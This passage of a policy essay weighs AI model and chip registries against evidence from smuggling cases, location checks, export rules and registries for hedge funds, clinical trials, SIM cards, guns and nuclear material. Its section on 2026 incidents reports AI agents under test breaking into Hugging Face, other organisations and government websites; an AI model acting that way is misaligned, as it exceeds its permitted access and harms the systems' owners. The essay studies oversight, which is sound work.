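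Another group, UnemploymentLabs, examined the published weights of Chinese models including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1. A developer begins training by filling the model with random numbers, a job divided among the processing units on each chip. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 such units and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so the two leave different statistical patterns in the weights. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that the patterns matched Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. The method can identify the type of chip and roughly how many were used, but not where they were. The developers may have rented them abroad, which was generally legal at the time. A registry couldn't have settled that either unless it recorded who rented which chips.

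Feldgoise says the government's own leads come from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies that report themselves, and checks on buyers abroad. The authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reports that they did so only for shipments already under investigation, so the trackers helped build cases against existing suspects and didn't identify new suspects.

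Feldgoise counts more than ten smuggling schemes that indictments and journalism have brought to light. No registry exposed any of them. In at least the Megaspeed case, though, the useful step was comparing two counts of the same chips, and reporters had to do it.

Nvidia draws a different conclusion from the court cases. It told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in them came to less than 0.5 per cent, and called smuggling "a nonfactor". The dispute is about the extent of any diversion the courts have not dealt with, which Nvidia's figure leaves out.

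### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Chips can be moved after they are sold, so American legislators want a way to check their location. In March 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would require such a check for advanced AI chips. CSET compared five methods: in-person visits, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person visits and one kind of geolocation, called ping-based verification, met all four criteria.

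Ping-based verification relies on the speed of light. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 2 milliseconds later, the chip can be no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the check can only prove that a chip is close to a server, not that it is far away.

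According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), each chip would sign its answers with a secret key stored in its hardware, which would make it harder for another machine to answer in its place. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case would have failed this check because they had no keys.

Checking chips' locations by ping looks cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated in 2024 that a software version would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that visits take a great deal of labour. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is strong evidence for preferring pings to visits, but much weaker evidence of how many smuggled chips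 a government would find, since the scenarios are simulations and smugglers would adapt. Feldgoise expects the extra trouble to deter some smuggling but calls the amount unknowable.

El Español reports that CSET thinks the method would struggle to locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 kilometres, even in good conditions. That is enough to tell Singapore from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet can't respond.

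A registry would help with chips that stop responding to location checks, because officials can notice a missing response only if they know the chip exists. Suppose 100,000 exported chips should respond every week, but 3,000 are idle or broken, and smugglers have taken another 500 to China and disconnected them. In the first week, 3,500 chips don't respond, and one in seven of those is smuggled. If nine-tenths of the idle or broken chips are responding again three months later, 800 chips remain unresponsive, 500 of them smuggled. Officials would then have a short list worth investigating and could use the registry to find out whom to ask. IAPS also suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry.

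Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, but TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as an optional update for customers to install. A smuggler wouldn't install it, and if only honest buyers did, officials couldn't treat a missing location report as suspicious, because most chips without one would belong to people who had declined the update.

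### What the export rule of November 2026 requires

Location checks also fail to detect customers who use chips remotely. A Chinese company can rent a computer in another country over the internet while its chips stay where their owner said they were. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to restrict such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full theoretical speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule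 covers far smaller arrangements than the American reporting order did. The bureau adds up capacity across data centres that share work, so a customer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its order between linked sites.

Suppose a data centre in Japan wants to buy 2,000 chips from an American supplier. The supplier must ask about the data centre's customers, including who owns them, and keep records of the checks. If the data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), which makes shipping without a licence very risky. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the duty continues after the sale. If the data centre later starts renting enough capacity to a Chinese company, it needs authorisation to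 keep using the chips it has already installed. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a licence, and officials will decide each application case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

This is licensing backed by record-keeping. Companies keep the records unless an official asks for them, so the government has no list of who rents what. The closest thing to registration applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks the risk of diversion is higher than normal. Advanced chips going to those countries now need a licence, but recipients headquartered in the United States can report to the government every month instead.

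Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the bureau skipped the usual period of public comment before the rule took effect. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) advises companies throughout the supply chain to prepare for enforcement inquiries, but the rule is too new to have produced any findings. The rule depends on suppliers investigating their own customers, and the visits by salespeople suggest that such checks can fail. The presumption of knowledge should make suppliers more careful, since they can no longer protect a sale by not asking questions, but it won't stop a data centre that supplies convincing false records.

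### The incidents of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show how hard it can be to trace an attack to a company, even a famous one.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until four days later, on 20 July.

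A registry of models would not have shortened those four days. It would have listed OpenAI along with every other large developer, but OpenAI's entry would not have described what its agents did the previous weekend. A registry of clusters might have saved a little time if the traffic came directly from a registered building. The most useful records were OpenAI's own logs of its agents' activity.

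Anthropic's case took longer to emerge. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic could have noticed that a test had reached real computers only by watching the test or checking the logs. It already knew who owned the models, so it didn't need a registry for that. In September the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. In that case too, the developer had the missing information.

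The EU's AI Office already knew of OpenAI when, according to LawAI, the company did not report the RubyGems incident. The office needed an account of what had happened, which an entry on a list of models could not have provided. California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking, and it identified the company without difficulty.

In all these cases, the missing information was mainly about conduct, which New York's incident-reporting duty addresses directly. But the incidents were easy tests of traceability, because OpenAI and Anthropic are well known, kept records and eventually examined their own behaviour. Chip records would matter more if the attacker were an unknown group running stolen weights.

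### Few developers and many chips

The small number of large developers makes it hard to judge a model registry by what it finds. Suppose 20 developers have to register, and each has a 2% chance in any year of hiding a model. The chance that none of them hides anything over three years is 0.98^60, or about 30%, and in that case even a perfect registry would find no hidden models. The existing schemes also have different thresholds and ask for different information, so pooling their results wouldn't help much.

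Chips offer a better test, because there are millions of them and smugglers have probably diverted hundreds of thousands. Malaysia may be the first country to try it. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose the AI chips they import and the power they use. Officials could repeat the Megaspeed comparison for every data centre in the country by checking those figures against customs and electricity records.

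## What registration has achieved in other fields

Some government registries in other fields have run long enough to show results. The most careful studies are of hedge funds, and they suggest that registration improves the behaviour of those who register. Registries of clinical trials, phone cards, guns and nuclear material provide more evidence about people who would rather not comply, and their results are less encouraging.

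### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Many American managers once avoided registering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In December 2004 the SEC adopted a rule requiring most of them to register by February 2006. A federal court struck the rule down in June 2006, and the SEC let the new registrants withdraw. Congress restored the requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act, with a deadline of March 2012. Researchers could therefore study the same industry with and without the requirement.

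To register, managers had to file a form, keep detailed records, appoint a compliance officer and admit inspectors. The SEC estimated the cost at $45,000 to start and $25,000 a year after that.

Researchers can't see directly whether a fund misreports its results, so they look for patterns in monthly returns that honest investing should rarely produce. If a fund reports many small gains and hardly any small losses, its manager may be reporting small losses as gains. Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge fraud, reported losses in only 16 of 215 months. Unusually high December returns are also suspicious, because managers' annual pay depends on the year's final figures.

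*Mandatory Registration and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2013) compared 395 managers who registered because of the 2004 rule with 627 who had registered earlier. Before the rule, 53.4% of the new registrants' funds showed at least one of five suspicious patterns. Over the next two and a half years, that share fell by 7.3 percentage points, or about a seventh, relative to the earlier registrants' funds.

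The true improvement may be larger, because such tests also flag some honest funds by chance. If five independent tests each flagged 10% of honest funds, 41% of honest funds would fail at least one (1 − 0.9^5), and no regulation could lower that share. For three of the five patterns individually, the fall was between 41% and 53%.

After the court ruling, 119 of the new registrants withdrew. While registered, their funds had misreported no more than earlier registrants' funds, but after they left, misreporting was significantly higher again. These managers chose to leave, so the size of the change doesn't apply to a typical fund, though it may be a fair guide to the managers a regulator worries about most. Foreign funds outside the rule showed no change when it came in, which makes a worldwide cause less likely. *Regulatory Oversight and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* (Dimmock and Gerken,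 2016), the published version, reports the same pattern.

*Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (Honigsberg, 2019) studied all three changes in the law. Honigsberg, who also co-wrote the Stanford essay that urges caution about registering AI, counted two suspicious patterns and found 0.21 to 0.35 fewer per fund among new registrants than expected from the comparison funds.

Honigsberg's result for the 2004 rule is less solid than it looks, because well over half of the estimated effect comes from the comparison funds getting worse. Their average rose from 0.15 to 0.31, while the new registrants' average fell from 0.26 to 0.17. She replies that funds with no connection to American regulation followed the same trend as the comparison funds, so the new registrants would probably have got worse too without the rule. The Dodd-Frank result depends less on the comparison funds, whose average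 barely moved while the new registrants' fell from 0.39 to 0.13. Among the funds that withdrew, misreporting rose relative to the comparison funds as a whole, but not relative to the most similar ones.

Dodd-Frank also made it possible to separate the effect of the form from that of the inspections, because managers with less than $150 million in American assets had to file but were exempt from inspections and compliance rules. Their average fell from 0.46 to 0.12, about as much as under full regulation. Honigsberg attributes this to the form making managers state publicly whether they had an auditor, and who it was. Among the fully regulated new registrants that already had an auditor, 20 funds switched auditors after one of the two rules, 18 of them to one of the four largest firms. None of the comparison funds switched.

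This is the most favorable finding in the literature for a registry like New York's, which requires little more than a form. But Honigsberg's closest comparison, between managers just below and just above the $150 million line, rests on only 49 funds. The difference was not significant, and its margin of error, about 0.38 patterns per fund either way, is larger than the whole estimated effect of regulation. Inspections could therefore still matter a great deal. Dimmock and Gerken found a clear improvement among funds supervised by SEC offices with more hedge fund experience and no significant improvement among other funds, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

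The hedge fund form was also public. Investors could read about a manager's auditor, conflicts of interest and past offences, and they seem to have cared whether a fund was registered. Flows of money into the new registrants' funds rose by 5.7 percentage points a quarter, and money left the funds that later withdrew from registration at a similar rate. New York publishes only the names of the developers that have filed, so customers have much less to react to.

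In the year after the 2004 rule, the SEC examined 321 hedge fund managers and uncovered 23 cases of fraud, according to government figures that Dimmock and Gerken cite. Nobody knows how many of those cases it would have found without the rule. Honigsberg cites earlier work showing that investors could have avoided over 40% of the losses from fraud by avoiding the 5% of firms that looked riskiest based on their registration forms.

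This evidence covers only managers who registered. Dimmock and Gerken say that some managers who should have registered didn't, and that they had no clear way to identify those managers. They also cite a finding that about 2% of offshore funds appear to have lengthened the time investors must leave their money in, which qualified the funds for an exemption. So even in the best-studied case, we don't know what share of the managers who were required to register did so.

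Madoff's case shows that a second source can also fail. The SEC received eight complaints about him from six sources before he confessed in 2008, but its two investigations and three examinations did not find the fraud. In the earlier formula, q was high and r was close to zero.

### Clinical trials

Drug companies and universities are tempted to publish trials that succeed and leave out those that fail. Since 2007, American law has required sponsors of many trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post the results there, normally within a year of collecting the main data. Because the sponsor registers the trial near its start, anyone can later see if its results are missing.

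*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% in total, and compliance hadn't improved since July 2018. An investigation by the journal Science (2020) found that many sponsors were still ignoring the requirement to report results two years after a tougher rule had taken full effect.

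The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, ten times New York's daily penalty for failing to register an AI developer. A sponsor whose results were a year late could owe $3.65 million. But Goldacre told Fierce Biotech that, as far as his team knew, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never fined anyone (*More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view*). DeVito and colleagues think this lack of enforcement probably explains the poor compliance.

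They may be right, but their study covered trials under a single regime, with no comparison group under active enforcement. Differences between sponsors suggest that the ability to file matters too. Companies posted results on time for 50% of their trials, compared with 34% for other non-government sponsors and 31% for the US government. Sponsors that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few. None of them had much reason to expect a fine, so the better performers probably had staff whose job was to file. Large AI developers would probably resemble the drug companies more than a university department with one trial.

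The health department's inspector general looked at clinical trials that the National Institutes of Health had funded in 2019 and 2020, and found that the agency had failed to ensure that results were reported on time in about half of them. The Scientist's *NIH Fails to Enforce Rules for Reporting Clinical Trial Results* adds that the agency let some researchers who had missed the requirements start new trials. It could have put pressure on them without fining anyone, by withholding their next grants.

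The FDA still prefers warning letters to fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused a petition asking it to impose fines. As of April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. A single check by DeVito and colleagues had found more than 1,500 trials with no results. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page says that officials take into account any correction a sponsor makes after a warning, so a sponsor can reasonably hope to wait for a letter before correcting the problem and still avoid a fine.

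In March 2026 the FDA wrote to sponsors again, having found results missing for 29.6% of the trials it analysed. This figure isn't comparable with the 36% missing in 2020. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency didn't disclose which years it had examined, and Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* notes that the count may include sponsors with valid permission to delay reporting.

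The trial registry is nevertheless good at exposing late reporting. Outsiders found thousands of late reports without inspecting anybody, because each sponsor had put its own obligation to report on record. An AI registry could copy this by having developers register a training run when it begins and file safety results by a fixed date. Officials would then notice missing results, but only for runs that had been registered.

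*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the website listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, most of which the law didn't require to be registered. Sponsors register these partly because leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish trials that weren't registered at the start. Journal editors thus check for registration, as customers would in the 2024 design for an AI registry, but they have no influence over a sponsor that doesn't want to publish.

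### SIM cards

Well over a hundred countries make people show identification to buy a SIM card. Police hope this will help them trace threatening calls and deter criminals from making them. Good evidence that the rule reduces crime is hard to find, partly because governments usually introduce it across the whole country at once, leaving no region without it for comparison.

Mexico began registering mobile lines in 2009, when gangs were using prepaid phones for extortion and kidnapping. Legislators voted to abolish the registry in 2011, pointing out that recorded extortion calls had risen by about 40% between 2009 and 2010. The increase doesn't prove that registration was useless, since the drug war was getting worse and the calls might have risen even faster without it. Victims may also have become more willing to report them. A later scheme would have collected biometric data, but Mexico's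 Supreme Court struck it down before it could provide better evidence.

A more basic fault of the 2009 registry was that nobody reliably checked identities. People could register by text message with an identity number, so an extortionist could give a stranger's. If 1% of the entries in a registry of 80 million lines are false, criminals have 800,000 untraceable lines to choose from, and a gang needs only a few. Police who trust the registry may also question the wrong person.

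Phone users are more like people who rent computing power than like frontier developers, who are few and mostly known to officials by name. A cloud customer can open an account from another country, with someone else's identity documents or through a reseller, and close it when the job is done. A registry of cloud customers would need to verify identities from the start, or it would probably fill up with names that can't be traced to the real customers.

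### Firearms

A gun registry resembles a chip registry more closely, because both track objects with serial numbers. The United States has no general national registry of gun owners, but makers and dealers must keep records. When police recover a gun, federal officials can use its serial number to trace it from the maker to the dealer and the first buyer. They often can't trace it further, because many states don't require records of sales between private owners.

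In 2001 Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and Lisa Hepburn used traces of guns recovered from crimes to compare 25 American cities. Where state law required both registration and a licence to buy, dealers in the same state had originally sold about a third of the guns. Where it required neither, the share was over four-fifths. Criminals in the stricter states apparently found local guns harder to get. But only five cities had both requirements, and the study couldn't separate the effect of registration from that of licensing. Guns from other states are just as deadly, and the study didn't measure how many people were killed.

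Canada required owners nationwide to register rifles and shotguns, and abolished that part of its registry in 2012. Researchers disagree about the requirement's effect on homicide, in part because Canada tightened licensing under the same law and gun killings were already declining. In 2002 the auditor general reported that the wider firearms programme would cost more than a billion Canadian dollars, whereas the government had originally expected a net cost of about two million.

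Maryland's ballistic database shows that a registry built for detection can fail to detect much. A gun leaves marks on the cartridge cases it fires. From 2000, the state required a fired case from every new handgun sold there, so that police could match cases found at crime scenes to a gun and its buyer. By the time Maryland closed the database in 2015, it had collected more than 300,000 cartridge cases, cost about $5 million and helped solve almost no crimes. New York had closed a similar database three years earlier.

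The software was poor at picking the right cartridge case from so many. Even a tool that wrongly matched only one case in a thousand would have produced 300 false leads for each search. Many guns used in crimes were also missing from the database because they were too old or came from other states. American police have had more success with a federal system that stores marks from crime scenes and seized guns. It is far larger than Maryland's database was, but its entries come from criminal investigations rather than from every new handgun sold, so a search is more likely to find a true match.

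A chip's identifier, like a gun's serial number, either matches a record or doesn't. Trying to recognise a chip's activity from its power use, or to infer from a model's weights which chips trained it, is more like matching cartridge cases. These methods give a probable answer, and they produce more wrong answers as more chips or models are searched. Maryland built its collection of cartridge cases before it knew whether matching would work at that scale, which is a good argument for testing the methods for chips and models on a few data centres first.

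A criminal needs only one gun, though, while a frontier training run needs thousands of chips. A chip registry could therefore miss a few hundred chips and still make a large secret run difficult. With the same error rate, a gun registry could miss every weapon that matters. Untracked chips also stop being useful much sooner than untracked guns.

### Nuclear material

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declarations. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place.

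Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site and partly at plants it hadn't declared. Routine inspections covered only agreed points where declared material was supposed to be. The inspectors learned the extent of the programme in 1991 with help from defectors and foreign intelligence, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the United Nations had given them far wider powers.

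The earlier measurements were sound, but inspectors could have checked all the declared material for another ten years without learning about what Iraq had not declared. Many people had taken the clean reports to mean that Iraq had no weapons programme. Critics expect an AI registry to create the same kind of false assurance.

Registration worked better in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA analysed samples from the site and concluded that North Korea had done so several times. The declaration was valuable even though it was false, because it gave the chemists a specific claim to disprove. But finding the discrepancy didn't stop the programme. The country refused access to two suspected waste sites and tested a bomb in 2006.

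In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that adopt it declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples from walls and soil. They can then compare one declaration with another. If a country says it imported no centrifuge parts but a foreign supplier has reported selling it some, the inspectors know to ask about the discrepancy.

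No one can say how many secret nuclear programmes the protocol has detected or prevented, since the states that accept it are probably those with least to hide. Outside tips also matter. In 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

### Four conditions that seem to matter

The registries with better results tend to share some of these features: few enough registrants to check, a second source of information, penalties that officials actually impose, and an object that leaves a physical trail. Five fields are too few to prove that these features caused the results, but they do allow a comparison with AI.

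| Registry | Few registrants | Second source | Penalties used | Physical trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds | Thousands of managers | Auditors, investors, inspectors | Sometimes | Weak |
| Clinical trials | Thousands of sponsors | Strong for missing results, weak for unregistered trials | Hardly ever | Partial |
| SIM cards | Tens of millions of users | Weak where nobody checks identity | Mostly disconnection | Partial |
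| Firearms | Millions of owners | Dealers' records, recovered guns | Yes, but unevenly | Strong until resale |
| Nuclear material | Few states and sites | Strong since the 1990s | Rarely, and slowly | Strong |
| AI developers | Yes | Customers, for released models | Untested | Weak |
| AI chips | Few makers, many holders | Sales, customs and power records | Yes, for smuggling | Strong |

AI developers clearly meet the first condition. The SEC examined between 11% and 18% of registered managers a year from 2004 to 2015, but an office supervising twenty frontier developers could visit each of them every year. Annual visits would make false filings risky, though they would do nothing about a developer that hadn't filed.

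AI developers meet the second condition only when they sell something. Hedge funds publish monthly figures that outsiders can check for signs of cheating, and they need investors, who can leave. A developer that keeps a model to itself produces no comparable figures. The most encouraging evidence from finance therefore applies best to well-known companies with products on the market. It supports the hope that registration would make those companies more careful, but not the hope that it would reveal hidden laboratories.

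AI law most resembles the trial registry in its penalties. New York can impose fines, but so could the FDA, and the size of the possible fine had little visible effect on sponsors who never expected to pay it. Officials may be reluctant to punish late trial reports because they are minor and frequent offences, whereas a regulator might act at once on a secret frontier model, which would be rare and alarming. The record on trials is therefore a better guide to enforcement against late paperwork than against deliberate concealment.

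Chips leave a physical trail, and the smuggling cases show that prosecutors are willing to use penalties. Far more organizations and people hold chips than develop frontier models, but an authority can start with the few manufacturers and the largest buyers. Judged against these four conditions, a chip registry is more likely to detect something than a model registry.

The nuclear comparison still overstates what AI registration could achieve. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to reactor grade or bomb grade, but a chip used to answer customers' questions looks the same as one used to train a forbidden model. Uranium also leaves particles that survive a hurried clean-up. The IAEA deals with governments, which, unlike companies, can't easily move abroad or dissolve themselves.

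The comparison is even more limited because model weights can be copied. A country that ships its enriched uranium abroad no longer has it, and producing more is slow, whereas a developer can hand over a model's weights and still keep a copy. Registering chips may help officials find where someone trained a model, but they can't use it to count the copies that have been taken elsewhere.

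## How a duty to register can be justified before the evidence is in

Experience with hedge funds, phone cards and uranium inspections suggests what an AI registry might achieve, but it doesn't show what one would actually detect. Legislators have to decide without that evidence, because leaving the law unchanged also has consequences. Economists, AI researchers and judges apply different standards to such decisions, and the same registry can meet one standard and fail another.

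### Break-even analysis

American federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office during President Obama's first term, recommends that agencies ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify a rule when those benefits are very hard to estimate.

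Suppose registration costs C a year, counting what companies spend as well as what the state spends. Without it, there is a chance q each year of a disaster that would cost L, so the expected harm is qL a year. (In the earlier formula for detection value, q meant something else.) If registration prevents a share s of that harm, it saves s × qL, and it pays for itself when

s ≥ C/(qL)

Suppose a registry costs $50 million a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion, the expected harm is $10 million a year, and even a registry that prevented all of it would cost $40 million a year more than it saved. If there is instead a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and the registry would pay for itself by preventing 5% of that harm.

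The table gives the share of expected harm that this $50 million registry would have to prevent under different assumptions.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Can't pay | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | Can't pay | 50% | 5% |
| 0.01% | Can't pay | Can't pay | 50% |
| 0.001% | Can't pay | Can't pay | Can't pay |

*Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014) reports that American regulators then valued preventing one death at $9 million. At that rate, a loss of $1 trillion is equivalent to about 110,000 deaths.

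Nobody knows which row of the table is correct, and years without a catastrophe do little to settle it. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, a decade would still pass without one about 90% of the time. At 0.1% a year, the figure would be 99%, so a safe decade is almost no reason to prefer the lower estimate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and that those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

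The share s is just as uncertain, and it is usually much smaller than the detection value. Suppose half of the expected harm comes from work that developers hide. The registry raises the chance of finding that work by 0.15, as in the earlier example, and officials who find it prevent the harm half the time. Then s is 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5, or 3.75%, which is less than the 5% needed in the trillion-dollar case. If officials succeed four times in five, s rises to 6% and the registry is worth its cost. This estimate leaves out deterrence and any harm that officials prevent by reading honest filings, which nobody has measured either.

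A cheaper scheme has to prevent less harm to justify its cost. A form as short as New York's might cost $1 million a year in total, so it would have to prevent only 10% of the harm in the billion-dollar case and 0.1% in the trillion-dollar case. But a list of names and addresses also prevents less harm than a scheme with inspectors, sales records and audits, so supporters can't combine the costs of the short form with the benefits of the fuller scheme.

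### How much weight break-even analysis can bear

In his response to Sunstein, Farber says that break-even analysis may be useful in some cases but doubts that it should decide the hard ones. Sunstein says the method works best when an agency can put an upper or lower limit on the benefits. The decision is easy if the upper limit is clearly below the costs or the lower limit is clearly above them. Farber replies that an agency that can't estimate a risk may not be able to put reliable limits on it either. Officials failed to foresee that terrorists would use passenger jets as weapons, or that a tsunami would cause a nuclear meltdown. An agency that had set an upper limit on those risks would probably have set it too low.

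He also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that the expected harm from AI is $10 million a year, and a 10% chance that it is $20 billion a year. An official who considers only the more likely figure would reject a $50 million registry, because it would cost more than all the harm it could prevent. But the weighted average is about $2 billion a year (0.9 × $10 million + 0.1 × $20 billion), and on that figure the registry needs to prevent only 2.5% of the harm to break even.

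This reasoning can also justify too much. Anyone can make a rule pass by attaching a small enough chance to a large enough disaster, or make it fail by assuming a smaller chance. The White House budget office, whose guidance agencies follow, strongly recommends calculating the break-even point but treats the result as an aid to judgment, according to Farber. That seems about right for AI registration. The calculation can rule out a scheme that costs more than any plausible harm, and it makes people state their assumptions, but they can't use it to choose between the rows of the table.

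Break-even analysis also compares a registry only with doing nothing. If spending the same $50 million on testing models would prevent 8% of the harm, a registry that prevents 6% is a worse use of the money, even though it passes the break-even test.

### What the information would be worth

A registry can be valuable even if it prevents nothing directly, because the filings may help the government make a better decision about something else. Economists call this the value of information and calculate it by comparing a decision made with the information to the same decision made without it.

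Suppose a government is deciding whether to require AI developers to protect their model weights better. The rule would cost $200 million. If developers' security is weak, the rule would prevent $1 billion of harm, for a net gain of $800 million. If their security is already strong, it would prevent nothing and waste the $200 million. Officials think there is a 30% chance that security is weak.

If they have to decide at once, adopting the rule has an expected value of 0.3 × $800 million − 0.7 × $200 million, or $100 million. Doing nothing is worth zero, so they adopt the rule.

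Now suppose they could first learn from a registry whether security is weak. They would adopt the rule only if it was, for an expected gain of 0.3 × $800 million, or $240 million. The information is therefore worth $240 million minus $100 million, or $140 million. A registry that costs $50 million is worth buying, provided that waiting for the filings doesn't reduce the gain much.

That calculation assumes that the filings are true. Suppose developers always report strong security when they have it, but have only a 50% chance of admitting weak security. If they admit weakness, officials adopt the rule. If they report strong security, the chance of weakness falls to about 18%, and the rule is no longer worth its cost. The expected gain is 0.15 × $800 million, or $120 million. That is only $20 million more than officials would gain by deciding without the filings, which is less than the registry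 costs.

If the chance of an honest admission is only 30%, the value falls to zero. A report of strong security is then too unreliable to justify rejecting the rule, so officials should adopt it whether the filings report strong security or admit weakness. They could have made the same decision without asking the developers.

Even accurate filings can be worthless. By this measure, a government gains nothing from learning that security is weak if it has promised never to regulate AI, has already decided to adopt the rule, or has already read the same facts in a company's published report. This is the economic version of the demand by Guha and colleagues that an office name the decision the information would change. New York's registration form would have difficulty passing this test. Officials may use the owners' names and contacts to decide whom to telephone, but it is hard to think of a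 law that the legislature would pass or reject because of them.

A legislature may not know in advance which decisions it will face, and a registry's most useful filing may be one that nobody expected. It can therefore fairly require a little more information than today's decisions need, though this would be weak grounds for continuing to require it if several years of filings had changed nothing.

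### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that the need for evidence is a reason to require registration. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Ignorance about a danger can be a good reason to postpone a ban, since the ban may turn out to be pointless, but it is a poor reason to postpone a duty to report, because reports give the government the information it lacks.

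They add that the evidence now available is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users, and the company fixed the problems without publishing a report on their causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and the companies that regulation would affect fund or employ many of the researchers. A legislature that waits for published evidence therefore depends largely on the industry to produce it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

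Companies also have a legal reason to know less than they could. Lawyers advise them not to write down the dangers of their products because a court may later order them to hand over the document. Casper and colleagues argue that a duty to document risks would remove the temptation to leave them unrecorded, and that courts could then compare different developers' documents. This argument supports a duty to file risk assessments much better than a duty to file a name and address.

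The disagreement with people who want more evidence first may be smaller than it looks. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others ask for a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments. But they also call for a registry, without saying what part regulators should play in it. Both groups could accept a light duty to register now and argue about restrictions later.

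The weak point is the claim that such duties have almost no downside. Casper and colleagues say that the worst result of a badly placed threshold is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call practically negligible. That is roughly true of a short form, but not of every rule that fits their definition of process regulation. For example, they would have developers document where their computing clusters are, information that McKernon and colleagues left out of their registry because a saboteur could use it.

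A critic can go further and say that the argument would justify collecting any data. If a government may compel filings because it doesn't yet know what they will reveal, it may also compel AI companies to hand over every conversation their users have with a chatbot. Those conversations would certainly produce evidence, and by the same reasoning, the case for collecting them would be stronger the less officials knew about them beforehand.

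Casper and colleagues answer a related objection, that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. They say that heavier rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from knowing more. This is a good reply to a company that fears what the public will conclude, but it doesn't answer the chatbot's users, who object to the collection itself, whatever the government later does with the information.

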